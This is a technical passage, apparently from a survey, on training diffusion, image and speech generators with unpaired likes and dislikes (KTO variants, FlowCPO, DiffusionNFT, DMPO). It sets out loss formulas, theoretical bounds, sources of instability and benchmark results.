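$$\mathcal{L} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\beta s_i(\hat m_i - \hat b)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat b = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat m_i.$$

The batch average $\hat b$ replaces KTO's reference point, and training treats it as a constant. Unlike KTO's estimate, it uses the correctly matched answers and needs no extra passes through the model.

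This baseline depends on how many likes are in the batch. If seven likes have margins of 2 and one dislike has a margin of −2, the baseline is 1.5, whereas BCO's midpoint would be 0. Jindal and colleagues prove that no other shared baseline makes the centred margins less noisy. But their proof also shows that adding any fixed number to the batch average leaves the noise unchanged, so low noise doesn't justify placing the line between gains and losses at the average. Their experiments show that having some baseline helps. Using the batch average instead of no baseline raised the win rate by 5.3 to 9.3 percentage points in three settings, but they didn't compare it with KTO's mismatched estimate or BCO's midpoint.

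The random draws cause a second problem. Because $\sigma$ is curved, averaging it over noisy margins gives a different result from applying it to the true margin. The resulting error in the loss is at most $\beta/4$ times the typical noise in the centred margins, multiplied by the largest class weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, noise of 4 and weights of 1, the error is at most 0.1. This bound covers only the noise from sampling masks, not the gap between the ELBO and the true log-probability, which would remain even with unlimited draws.

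Jindal and colleagues reduce the noise with techniques from VRPO, an earlier method that trains diffusion language models on pairs. They draw one mask at each of several masking levels instead of several masks at one level. They also use the same masks for both models, so much of the noise cancels when one estimate is subtracted from the other. For example, if each estimate has a variance of 100 and their correlation is 0.9, the difference has a variance of 20, compared with 200 for independent masks.

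They trained LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion model, on two datasets. GPT-4o mini compared the trained model's answers with the original model's:

| Answers compared with LLaDA-8B-Instruct | kto-mix-14k | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO-KTO | 65.9% | 62.3% |
| LLaDA-1.5, trained with VRPO | 57.2% | 60.3% |
| Dataset's liked answers | 70.1% | 61.6% |
| Dataset's disliked answers | 47.3% | 40.0% |

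With GPT-4.1 mini as a second judge, ELBO-KTO scored 63.8% and 62.2%. After training on UltraFeedback, the model's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 79.5% to 82.8%, while its other test scores changed by less than a point.

LLaDA-1.5 was trained on about 350,000 pairs from other sources, so its lower win rates don't show that pairs are worse. The researchers made the UltraFeedback likes and dislikes by splitting pairs, but didn't train a pairwise method on the same data. The experiment therefore shows that KTO can work with an ELBO, but not whether a pairwise loss would have done better. When the researchers removed part of kto-mix-14k, removing likes did much more harm than removing dislikes, even though they reweighted the two classes to balance them.

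### When the error can grow without limit

A surrogate makes dislikes more dangerous. The trained model's denoising error can't fall below zero, so the surrogate for a liked image can't exceed $\beta$ times the reference model's error. But nothing limits how badly a model can denoise a disliked image. The simplest loss of this kind subtracts one error from the other:

$$\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\ell_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

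In the one-number example, the correct velocity is −3. If that image is disliked, predicting +97 lowers the loss by 10,000, and predicting +997 lowers it by a million. The gradient of a squared error grows with the error, so each step away from the correct velocity makes the next gradient larger. The same network also denoises the liked images, so its predictions for those get worse too.

Han, Liao and colleagues obtain this loss by removing the logistic function and the reference model from FlowDPO. With the logistic function, the loss can't go below zero, but it still decreases whenever the rejected image's error rises. Baidu's *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026), on an open image generator with 8 billion parameters, reports that DPO raised the error on rejected images excessively, which often led the model's internal representations to collapse.

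Baidu's team added two anchor losses, which are ordinary denoising errors on the winner and the loser with weights of 0.35 and 0.15. In the formula they print, $\beta$ is 0.05, so DPO pushes the loser's error up with a strength of at most 0.05, while the anchor pushes it down with a strength of 0.15. At these settings, raising the loser's error never lowers the total loss. The model trains on both images, with the winner given between 2.3 and 4 times the loser's weight. This is stable, but it is close to ordinary supervised training with extra weight on the winner.

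Diffusion-KTO deals with the problem through the shape of $\sigma$. As the error on a disliked image grows, the slope of $\sigma$ shrinks much faster than the gradient of the squared error rises, so the overall gradient increasing the error shrinks toward zero. However, nothing in the loss reduces the error afterwards.

### FlowCPO's two mirrored velocity fields

Han, Liao and colleagues turn the dislikes into something to fit. Their method, FlowCPO (Flow Contrastive Preference Optimization), keeps a moving average of the trained model, $v_{\mathrm{old}}$, and builds two velocity fields on opposite sides of it:

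$$\mu_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + b\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}), \qquad \nu_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} - b\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

The number $b$ is positive and normally 0.5. The loss fits the first field to the likes and the second to the dislikes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FlowCPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big\Vert\mu_\theta - (\varepsilon - y)\big\Vert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big\Vert\nu_\theta - (\varepsilon - y)\big\Vert^2, \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

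Suppose that, for one noisy image, the old model predicts a velocity of 0, and the target velocities average +1 for liked images and −1 for disliked ones. With $b = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best prediction for $v_\theta$ is 2. This puts $\mu_\theta$ at +1 and the mirrored field $\nu_\theta$ at −1, so both match their targets. Training has to move the model away from the disliked images to bring the mirrored field closer to them.

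Both terms are squares, so the loss can't be negative. Expanding them for $\lambda = 1$ shows how FlowCPO differs from the simple signed loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FlowCPO}} = b\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{signed}} + b(b-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\Vert v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}\Vert^2 + b(b+1)\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\Vert v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}\Vert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

With $b = 0.5$, a disliked image contributes −0.5 times the trained model's squared error and +0.75 times that model's squared distance from the old model to the loss. For a large enough change, the second term outweighs the first, so the model can't keep lowering the loss by increasing its error without limit while the old model stays fixed.

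The loss is the sum of an average over likes and a separate average over dislikes, so in principle it could train on individually rated images. But Han, Liao and colleagues used paired data. For one dataset, they generated 16 images per prompt with the reference model, scored them automatically, and kept the best and the worst. The other dataset consisted of public comparisons. Both contain a like and a dislike for every prompt, which product logs rarely do. If a prompt had only dislikes, the loss would still push the model away from those images, but there would be no liked image to push it toward.

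### Does the loss bound a divergence?

FlowCPO's theoretical aim is to minimise the forward KL from $p^+$ to the model that $\mu_\theta$ defines, plus $\lambda$ times the forward KL from $p^-$ to the model that $\nu_\theta$ defines. For either field, let $P$ be the target, $Q$ the model, $\mathcal{L}_v$ the average squared error in velocity, and $S$ the average squared difference between the scores of the noisy data and of the model. The KL equals the average product of the velocity error and the score difference, so

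$$\mathrm{KL}(P \Vert Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathcal{L}_v\,S} \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_v + \tfrac14 S.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because $\big(\sqrt{\mathcal{L}_v} - \tfrac12\sqrt S\big)^2$ can't be negative. If $S$ stays below a constant for every setting of the network, the loss bounds the KL up to that constant.

To guarantee this, Han, Liao and colleagues assume that image and noise are mixed along a straight line, that the images have finite variance, and that there are fixed limits on the velocity fields' size at the origin and rate of change. They also assume that the score of the noisy data stays bounded on average as the noise goes to zero. A finite dataset fails this last condition, because with very little noise its distribution concentrates in narrow spikes around the training images, and the score grows like $1/t$. The theorem therefore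 applies to an idealised smooth distribution of images.

Even then the bound may be loose. If the constant is 50, lowering the loss from 5 to 4 lowers the bound from 55 to 54, but the KL itself might stay at 3. The bound also applies to the models defined by $\mu_\theta$ and $\nu_\theta$, while users get $v_\theta$. With $b = 0.5$, $v_\theta$ is twice as far from the old model as $\mu_\theta$ is.

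The old model also moves during training, which can make training unstable. In the example above, the best prediction for $v_\theta$ is always 2 more than the old model's, because likes and dislikes are equally common at that noisy image. As the moving average follows, the target rises to 3, then 4, well past the liked average of 1. The loss can't be negative, but that doesn't prevent the drift, because the loss grows along the way. The algebra for other proportions gives a drift that stops where likes outweigh $\lambda$ times the dislikes and has no stable stopping point where they don't. In the experiments, training diverged at $\lambda = 10$, as we would expect from this. At the default $\lambda = 1$, Han, Liao and colleagues trained for at most 2,000 steps and kept the version with the best validation score. They acknowledge that a nonnegative loss doesn't guarantee stable training.

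### Fresh samples in DiffusionNFT

The mirrored fields come from *DiffusionNFT* (2025), which uses them for reinforcement learning. In each round, the old model generates new images and a scorer gives each one a probability $q$ of being good. The loss for an image is

$$q\,\big\Vert\mu_\theta - (\varepsilon - y)\big\Vert^2 + (1-q)\,\big\Vert\nu_\theta - (\varepsilon - y)\big\Vert^2.$$

So an image with $q = 0.7$ counts 70% as a like and 30% as a dislike. Training needs only the finished images, not the steps that produced them.

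Fresh samples remove much of the drift. The old model is now exactly a mixture of the good and bad distributions, which is the assumption behind DDRO and RDRO, here true by construction. If a share $\alpha$ of the old model's images are good at a given noisy image, and their average velocity is $u^+$, the best prediction is

$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{2\alpha}{b}\,\big(u^+ - v_{\mathrm{old}}\big).$$

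The model always moves towards the good images, and the movement shrinks to zero once the good images look like the rest of its output. By contrast, training on FlowCPO's stored images keeps moving the model away from the disliked ones even after it has stopped producing anything like them.

But DiffusionNFT needs a scorer for images that no user has seen, and it isn't entirely stable. *DiffusionART* (2026) reports that losses of this kind need a carefully tuned moving average. It traces the instability to a hidden force in the loss, which is only partly canceled by training on good and bad samples together.

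### Which guarantees survive?

| Result for models with known probabilities | With a denoising surrogate |
|---|---|
| Total variation limits KTO's loss, and Jensen-Shannon limits BCO's | holds |
| BCO's loss is an upper bound on DPO's | holds for the surrogate version of DPO |
| BCO and KLDO lead to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,R^{1/\beta}/Z$ | no longer guaranteed |
| DDRO and RDRO lead to $p^+$ under the mixture assumption | no longer guaranteed |
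| QRPO knows its normaliser | no longer guaranteed |
| Supervised training on likes leads to $p^+$ | holds, using the denoising error as the loss |

The limits on KTO's and BCO's losses hold for any scorer, so replacing the log-ratio with a different number doesn't affect them. They also apply to Diffusion-KTO's logistic version, because once the noise is fixed, the reward for a step depends only on the image and its prompt. The inequality that connects BCO to DPO holds for any two numbers.

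The results about the final model no longer hold, because they convert a score back into a probability. True density ratios $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ average exactly 1 over the reference model's outputs, which is why RDRO needs no reference point. QRPO also relies on this fact. In the rotation example, the surrogate is negative for every image, so the ratios it implies average less than 1. A loss could change these scores without changing what the model generates.

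Han, Sun and Lin measured the errors on artificial data with known probabilities. For a model trained to convergence on a fixed dataset, they prove that the weights $w(t) = (1-t)/t$ remove the main residual, leaving only a boundary term that vanishes as the smallest noise level goes to zero. In 32 dimensions, these weights cut the average error in the log-probability from 19.4 to 3.0. The proof does not cover a model in the middle of preference training. When they used the surrogate with ordinary weights for reinforcement learning in 32 dimensions, the model reached a reward of 0.91 while the average error in the log-ratio was 1,383. A surrogate can apparently guide training usefully even when its probability estimates are far off. Training also tended to be more stable when the model used for comparison was updated regularly instead of kept frozen, as in DPO and KTO.

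Losses that only average log-probabilities don't need the conversion. The average denoising error over images from a distribution is lowest for the velocity field that generates that distribution, just as the average negative log-probability is lowest for the distribution itself. This holds even though the two measures disagree about individual images. Supervised training on liked images therefore still leads to $p^+$, given enough data and a flexible enough network.

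The same argument extends to PMPO's loss on dislikes alone. When the denoising error replaces the negative log-probability, that loss is $\beta$ times the average error on the reference model's images minus the average error on the disliked ones. If the reference model is a mixture of $p^+$ and $p^-$ and $\beta$ has the correct value, the loss equals $\beta - 1$ times the average error on liked images, so the optimum is again $p^+$. If $\beta$ is too small, as with $\beta = 1$ in the three-output example, some images have a negative total weight, and the model can lower the loss without limit by denoising them badly.

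## How well do these methods work on images?

A year before KTO, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) used likes and dislikes to train an image generator in *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*. They asked people whether images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open text-to-image model, matched their prompts. The prompts combined an object with a number, a colour or a background, such as two green dogs in a city. Raters saw three images for the same prompt at a time and marked each one good or bad, so every image had its own rating but raters could still compare. They marked 46.5% of the 27,528 images good and 48.5% bad, and skipped the rest. They rated 70% of images good for colour prompts, but only 34% for counting prompts.

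The team first trained a small network to predict the rating from an image and its prompt. They then fine-tuned the generator on its own images, weighting each one by its predicted rating. A bad image gets a weight near zero, so the generator learns almost nothing from it instead of learning to avoid it.

Nine raters then compared the new model's images with the original model's on each of 120 prompts. In half of the comparisons, at least seven of them thought the new images matched the prompt better. They slightly favoured the original on image quality, by 15% to 10%. Quality fell much more when the team trained only on the rated images. The FID score, which measures how far generated images are from real ones, rose from 13.97 to 26.59. Adding 16,000 unrated images from the generator and 625,000 images from the web brought it down to 16.76.

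Most of the benefit was available without training the generator. When the team generated 16 images with the original model and kept the four with the highest predicted ratings, at least seven raters preferred these for matching the prompt in 46% of comparisons, with no loss of quality. The trained model matched prompts somewhat better than this selection did, but its images looked worse. Its practical advantage is that it generates only as many images as the user needs, while selection generates four times as many.

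### Diffusion-KTO

Diffusion-KTO, from 2024, dropped the reward function and trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 directly on likes and dislikes. The base model dates from 2022, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Li and colleagues counted a Pick-a-Pic image as liked if it had won at least one comparison, which gave better scores than counting only images that had won all their comparisons.

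Diffusion-KTO worked best when likes made up 80% of each training batch, though they were about a quarter of the data. That is four likes for every dislike, whereas for text the KTO paper recommends giving likes at most 1.5 times the total weight of dislikes.

Li and colleagues illustrated the three utility functions with a small diffusion model that generates points in a plane. They placed the liked points to the left of the model's usual output and the disliked points just below the liked ones. With the concave function, the model avoided the disliked points so strongly that it overshot the liked region. With the convex function, the result was much like supervised training on the liked points, and the model still produced some disliked ones. The result with KTO's logistic function was between these two.

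These are Diffusion-KTO's win rates against three other versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. PickScore is a reward model that predicts which image people will prefer for a prompt, the aesthetics score rates an image without using the prompt, and CLIP measures how well the image and prompt match.

| Opponent | People | PickScore | Aesthetics | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% | 85.2% | 86.0% | 62.0% |
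| Supervised training on liked images | 72% | 72.8% | 56.4% | 64.8% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 69% | 61.8% | 74.2% | 53.2% |

The human study collected only 300 judgements. If the three comparisons had 100 each, the margin of error on the 69% is about 9 points, so people probably preferred Diffusion-KTO to Diffusion-DPO, but by an uncertain amount. On the automatic scores, Diffusion-KTO has a clearer advantage in appearance than in following the prompt. On PartiPrompts, another set of prompts, it beat Diffusion-DPO 66.2% of the time on aesthetics, 52.7% on PickScore and 49.6% on CLIP. The paper also reports win rates for two other reward models, ImageReward and HPS v2, but seems to have swapped their columns.

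Training also passed on the preferences of Pick-a-Pic's users, some of whom had asked for sexual or otherwise inappropriate images. On prompts from that dataset, a safety filter flagged 5.4% of Diffusion-KTO's images, compared with 4.4% for the original model and 5.8% for Diffusion-DPO.

### A synthetic user's taste

Single ratings could be a way to adapt a generator to one person, because people who wouldn't compare pairs of images for hours might still click like or dislike. Li and colleagues tested this with two artificial users. For the first, who liked only red images, they strengthened the red in Pick-a-Pic images and labelled the altered versions as likes and the originals as dislikes. The second user liked images with an aesthetics score of at least 7 and disliked all others.

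Both models learned the intended preference. The first made its images redder while changing little else, and the second added detail, colour and texture. The loss can therefore teach a model a simple, consistent preference, but this test was much easier than learning from a real user. Every red image had a disliked version that was otherwise identical, which gives the model even more information than an ordinary pair. Real users also change their minds and may rate only a few dozen images.

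### Did the dislikes help?

In *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) retested the released Diffusion-KTO model as a baseline for their own pairwise method, DMPO. They trained a new supervised model for the comparison. The scores are averages on Pick-a-Pic prompts, with PickScore multiplied by 100 to match the other papers. SDXL is a larger and newer version of Stable Diffusion.

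| Training | PickScore, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.66 | −0.15 | 22.03 | 0.51 |
| Supervised, liked images | 21.24 | 0.50 | 22.24 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 21.06 | 0.08 | 22.56 | 0.76 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 21.20 | 0.53 | | |
| DMPO | 21.65 | 0.54 | 22.64 | 0.86 |

Diffusion-KTO again beat Diffusion-DPO, but it was no longer clearly better than supervised training on the liked images. The 2024 study had found a large advantage over supervised training in both human evaluations and PickScore. Each study trained its own supervised model, so the 2024 baseline may have been weaker.

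Supervised training probably did so well on Stable Diffusion 1.5 because the Pick-a-Pic images came from stronger models, an early version of SDXL and an improved version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. A weak model can learn a lot by imitating such images, whether or not anyone rated them. On SDXL, which had less to gain from imitation, Diffusion-DPO did better than supervised training. Diffusion-KTO's good results may therefore come as much from its 80% share of likes as from its use of dislikes. Testing Diffusion-KTO on SDXL would help separate the two effects, but the comparison doesn't include such a model.

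### Changing the divergence but keeping the pairs

DMPO uses the same pairs as Diffusion-DPO but a different divergence. Let $u$ be the winner's surrogate reward minus the loser's, so that the model's predicted chance of the recorded result is $\sigma(u)$. DMPO sets a target for this chance slightly below 1, written $1 - \eta$, and minimises the reverse KL from the prediction to the target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DMPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(u)\log\frac{\sigma(u)}{1-\eta} + \sigma(-u)\log\frac{\sigma(-u)}{\eta}\right].$$

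Li, Xu and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO minimises a forward KL and therefore spreads probability over everything people might want, while the reverse KL, which DMPO minimises, concentrates it on what they want most. In their example with points in a plane, 60% of the preferred points formed one cluster and 40% another, and DMPO concentrated on the larger cluster. On real images, this could produce sharper results or lose a style that many people like. The scores in the table don't measure variety, so they can't show which happened.

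The FlowCPO paper classifies the flow version of DPO as a reverse-KL method, and both that description and this account are correct. The reverse KL defines DPO's ideal model, but DPO trains by classifying pairs, which minimises a forward KL from the labels to the predictions.

DMPO's loss also weights pairs differently from DPO's. For each pair, its gradient raises $u$ with strength $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)\,(\log 99 - u)$, which is 1.15 at $u = 0$ and 0.06 at $u = -5$. DPO's strength rises from 0.5 to 0.99 over the same range. DMPO therefore gives little weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict the model, much as KTO does with single samples. It also stops raising $u$ at 4.6, while DPO keeps raising it. Either property could help on noisy data, so DMPO's success isn't clear evidence that concentrating on one kind of image is better.

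The effect of the divergence was smaller on newer models. DPO raised the PickScore of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow model with 2.5 billion parameters, by 0.53 to 0.66 on the three prompt sets, and DMPO added another 0.13 to 0.31. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diffusion-KTO's PickScore fell between those of the two pairwise methods. The choice of pairwise loss mattered more there than whether the data came in pairs, although none of these experiments varied the loss and the pairing separately.

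### FlowCPO on a newer model

Han, Liao and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They compared FlowCPO, which fits two mirrored velocity fields to the likes and dislikes, with the pairwise FlowDPO and with supervised training on the winners alone. GenEval tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions, and a second test checks whether the model writes requested words correctly. Both are scored from 0 to 1. The table gives the results at a guidance scale of 3.0. Guidance exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, and a scale of 1.0 turns it off.

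| Training | GenEval, own images | Text, own images | GenEval, other models' images | Text, other models' images | ImageReward, other models' images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Winners only | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| FlowDPO | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| FlowCPO, $b = 0.5$ | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| FlowCPO, $b = 1$ | | | 0.70 | 0.56 | 1.02 |

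When the training images came from the model itself, FlowCPO scored slightly higher than FlowDPO on GenEval and much higher on text. The difference was larger without guidance, where FlowCPO scored 0.76 on GenEval and 0.83 on text, against 0.59 and 0.51 for FlowDPO. Guidance requires a second prediction at every step, so a model that works well without it needs less compute to run. In a separate test of general image quality, FlowCPO also scored higher on two reward models, ImageReward (1.25 against 1.04) and UnifiedReward. Neither was used to select the training images, so this advantage isn't just a result of training on images chosen by the same models that scored the results.

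With images from other models, FlowCPO still had the best GenEval score, but training on the winners alone did better on PickScore, ImageReward and several other measures. One likely reason is that the disliked images contain mistakes that Stable Diffusion 3.5 wouldn't make, so learning to avoid them does little to correct its own faults, while the winners are still useful examples of good images. The weaker results may also come partly from less relevant data. With Stable Diffusion 3.5's own images, the team trained a separate model for each test on data selected for that test, but it used a single model for all the tests when training on other models' images.

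The team also varied how training used the dislikes, this time selecting the images only for GenEval. Pushing away means subtracting the denoising error on disliked images, while mirroring is FlowCPO's approach with $b = 0.5$:

| Use of dislikes | Weight | GenEval, no guidance | GenEval, guidance 3.0 | ImageReward, guidance 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.03 |
| Pushing away | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.07 |
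| Pushing away | 1 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.28 |
| Mirroring | 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 1.04 |
| Mirroring | 1 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.01 |

At a weight of 0.1, the dislikes helped about equally with either approach. At a weight of 1, pushing away undid nearly all of the improvement without guidance and severely damaged general quality, as expected from a loss that can fall without limit. FlowCPO made this larger weight usable, which accounted for most of its advantage. At a weight of 10, training diverged with both approaches. Mirroring at a weight of 1 raised the GenEval score but slightly lowered several general quality scores compared with using no dislikes.

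### DiffusionNFT and fresh images

*DiffusionNFT* starts from the same model but scores newly generated images throughout training. It raised the GenEval score from 0.24 to 0.98 within about 1,000 steps, without guidance. FlowGRPO, which applies the reinforcement learning method GRPO to flow models, reached 0.95 after more than 5,000 steps and needed guidance. Across four tasks, DiffusionNFT reached similar results 3 to 25 times faster.

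In a second experiment, *DiffusionNFT* trained one model on five rewards. It scored 0.94 on GenEval, 0.91 on text and 23.80 on PickScore. FlowGRPO needed a separate model for each measure to reach 0.95, 0.92 and 23.50, and each of those models did much worse on at least one of the other two measures. The DiffusionNFT model also had the highest scores on aesthetics, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, which it hadn't trained on. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) has since adapted the method to generators that predict an average velocity over a longer stretch of the path, which lets them make an image in fewer steps.

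When the team removed the loss on bad images in these experiments, the rewards collapsed almost at once. This is surprising, because training only on good images worked reasonably well in the FlowCPO experiments. Perhaps the difference is that FlowCPO trains on a fixed set of stored images, while DiffusionNFT keeps training on its own latest output, so small faults in its good images can build up from one round to the next.

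DiffusionNFT's final GenEval score is well above FlowCPO's 0.84, but its training also used much more information. In each round, a program or reward model scored 1,152 new images, 24 for each of 48 prompts. DiffusionNFT then compared each image's score with the average for its prompt, as PMPO does with text. This comparison isn't possible with a single click on a single image.

### Images that people rated one at a time

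None of these later experiments trained on human ratings of individual images. Diffusion-KTO split comparisons into likes and dislikes, FlowCPO kept its data in pairs, and DiffusionNFT used automatic scores. No published image generator appears to have been trained on individual human ratings with KLDO, DDRO or RDRO either. The closest work is Direct Discriminative Optimization, which uses no ratings.

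The data from 2023 would suit such a test well. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated every image, and people had rated nearly all of them. For each prompt, the model's output was therefore a mixture of good and bad images, as DDRO and RDRO assume. A single value of $\alpha$ would be wrong, because the share of good images ranged from 34% for counting to 70% for colours. But with about ten images per prompt on average, a developer could roughly estimate $\alpha$ for each kind of prompt. The comparison could include supervised training on only the good images, which would show whether using the bad ones as well improves the model.

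### Reward models as judges

Most of the evidence on images comes from reward models, and some of it is partly circular. PickScore, Diffusion-KTO, Diffusion-DPO and DMPO were all trained on the comparisons in Pick-a-Pic. A high PickScore shows that a model has learned the preferences of that dataset's raters, which other people may not share. Win rates can also make small differences look large. Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO on PickScore 61.8% of the time, although their average scores were 20.91 and 20.79.

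Different scoring models can also miss different faults. Without guidance, the FlowDPO model trained on other models' images had an aesthetics score of 5.72, the highest of any model in the FlowCPO study, but its GenEval score fell slightly to 0.23 and its ImageReward was negative. The aesthetics score depends only on the image, so an attractive image can score very well even if it doesn't match the prompt. Lee and colleagues' reward function had learned little about image quality, because raters had mainly judged whether images matched their prompts. It gave their model the same average score of 0.79 with and without the web images that had improved its FID from 21.02 to 16.76.

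Judges trained on comparisons are also weak at creating likes and dislikes because their scores can run higher for some prompts than for others. *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models* (2024) tests this use more directly, by using a reward model to classify individual images. Its benchmark has 27,500 images for 550 prompts, and three people labelled each image by whether it matched its prompt. One measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen good image scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one. If the two images can come from different prompts, a judge could rank the images for every prompt perfectly and still do badly. For example, it might give good images 1 and bad ones 0 for the prompt "five dogs", but 4 and 3 for "a red dog". A threshold of 2 would then make every image for "a red dog" a like and every image for "five dogs" a dislike.

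## How well do they carry over to video, speech and music?

Many speech generators write a sequence of tokens, as chatbots do. Each token stands for a short piece of sound, and a second network turns the tokens into audio. An utterance's log-probability is therefore as easy to compute as that of a chatbot's answer, so KTO needs no change. The same is true of some music models, which write notes as text. Most video and sound-effect generators work by removing noise instead, so KTO needs a surrogate for the likelihood, as it does with image generators.

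The experiments below use KTO, half of BCO's loss, reward-weighted likelihood or DiffusionNFT's mirrored velocity fields. None uses KLDO, DDRO or RDRO, so they can't show how well losses built to estimate a divergence or a density ratio work for video, speech or music.

### A Japanese word with two readings

The Japanese word 辛い is read *karai* when it means spicy and *tsurai* when it means hard. In *Data-efficient Targeted Token-level Preference Optimization for LLM-based Text-to-Speech*, Kotoge and Sasaki (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter speech model to choose the right reading from context. GPT-5 wrote 5,000 sentences containing the word, and a text-to-speech model generated ten recordings of each, five in a female voice and five in a male voice.

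These utterances were rated by counting character errors in a speech recogniser's transcripts, without human raters. For each sentence, the correct reading with the fewest errors became a like, and the incorrect reading with the most became a dislike.

The model tended to read a sentence correctly every time or wrongly every time, so only 10.5% of the utterances had both a good and a bad version. DPO could therefore use only 1,500 paired samples, while KTO could use 9,000 single ones. (If 1,500 is the number of pairs, DPO had 3,000 utterances, a third as many as KTO.) The table shows how often each model chose the correct reading, and includes results from a similar test on a Chinese character with two readings. "Token-level KTO" is Kotoge and Sasaki's own method.

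| Training | Japanese, female voice | Japanese, male voice | Character errors, female voice | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.3% | 66.8% | 12.8% | 64.5% |
| Supervised, likes only | 67.4% | 65.4% | 11.9% | |
| DPO, pairs | 70.6% | 69.3% | 12.0% | 68.2% |
| KTO, pairs | 65.4% | 65.1% | 6.6% | 71.2% |
| KTO, single samples | 93.3% | 95.2% | 7.9% | 83.2% |
| Token-level KTO, pairs | 68.1% | 70.1% | 5.9% | 74.6% |
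| Token-level KTO, single samples | 94.9% | 95.8% | 7.5% | 89.8% |

On the paired data, KTO chose the correct Japanese reading less often than both DPO and the untrained model. KTO gained nearly 30 points from the data that DPO had to discard. Supervised training on 6,000 likes gained nothing, probably because the model already read most of those sentences correctly. KTO's gain must therefore have come largely from the roughly 3,000 dislikes, many of them for sentences that the model always misread.

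Dislikes work unusually well for this task because the word has only two readings, so making the wrong one less probable makes the right one more probable. A dislike for a dull melody or a clumsy video, however, rules out only one of countless possible outputs and gives little indication of what to produce instead.

The shortage of pairs also depends on how the developer judges the outputs. Kotoge and Sasaki judged each utterance as pass or fail, and five utterances often all passed or all failed, which left no pair. *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (2026) uses DPO, partly because it is already widespread in speech generation. It measures an error rate for each of several utterances and pairs the lowest with the highest. A graded measure like this yields a pair unless all the utterances tie, though both members may be good or both bad.

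### Weighting the tokens

A misread word takes up only a few of an utterance's tokens, but ordinary KTO responds to a dislike by lowering the probability of the whole utterance, including the words the model pronounced correctly. Kotoge and Sasaki's version first estimates which tokens were responsible for the rating.

They train two extra models with KTO. One, $\pi^+$, learns from the original labels, and the other, $\pi^-$, learns from the same data with likes and dislikes swapped. A token that $\pi^+$ finds much more probable than $\pi^-$ does is typical of good utterances. For each token, the method divides the first model's probability by the second's, takes the logarithm and keeps the result within a fixed range. If $s_t$ is this log-ratio for the token at position $t$, the token's weight is

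$$w_t = e^{\mu s_t},$$

where $\mu$ is positive for liked utterances and negative for disliked ones. Training then applies KTO's value function to each token separately, using the token's own log-ratio reward and a reference point, and adds up the weighted values.

The log-ratio between the two extra models averaged 0.12 over all tokens. For the tokens of the ambiguous word, it averaged 0.22 in liked utterances and −1.54 in disliked ones. If $\mu$ is 1 for likes and −1 for dislikes, a token at 0.22 in a liked utterance gets a weight of 1.25, hardly more than the 1.13 for a token at 0.12. In a disliked utterance, a token at −1.54 gets 4.7 and one at 0.12 gets 0.9. The method therefore emphasizes the ambiguous word mainly in disliked utterances, where it was misread. Kotoge and Sasaki describe the reward on the target tokens as 12.8 times stronger, but that figure is the ratio of 1.54 to 0.12,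 and the weights differ by less.

With single samples, the weighting raised accuracy by 6.6 points in Chinese but by only 0.6 to 1.6 points in Japanese, where KTO was already above 93%. Training the two extra models took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

Three native speakers also rated the naturalness of the Japanese speech from 1 to 5. The average was 4.09 for the original model, 4.17 for KTO and 4.21 for token-level KTO. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores and didn't include DPO in the test, so the evidence for more natural speech is much weaker than the evidence for correct readings.

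### Do ratings of text apply to speech?

Developers who lack ratings of speech often convert a text dataset to audio and keep its labels. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) tested whether the labels still apply. They took 100 prompts with two chatbot answers each and had a speech model read the answers aloud. Some participants read the answers and others heard them. About nine people rated each answer in each format, using a slider from 1 to 100.

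The same answer had the higher average rating in both formats for 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance. Agreement rose when the researchers counted only prompts with a clear winner, which means many of the reversals involved answers of similar quality. But the effect of the format also differed between prompts by more than chance would explain, according to a statistical test.

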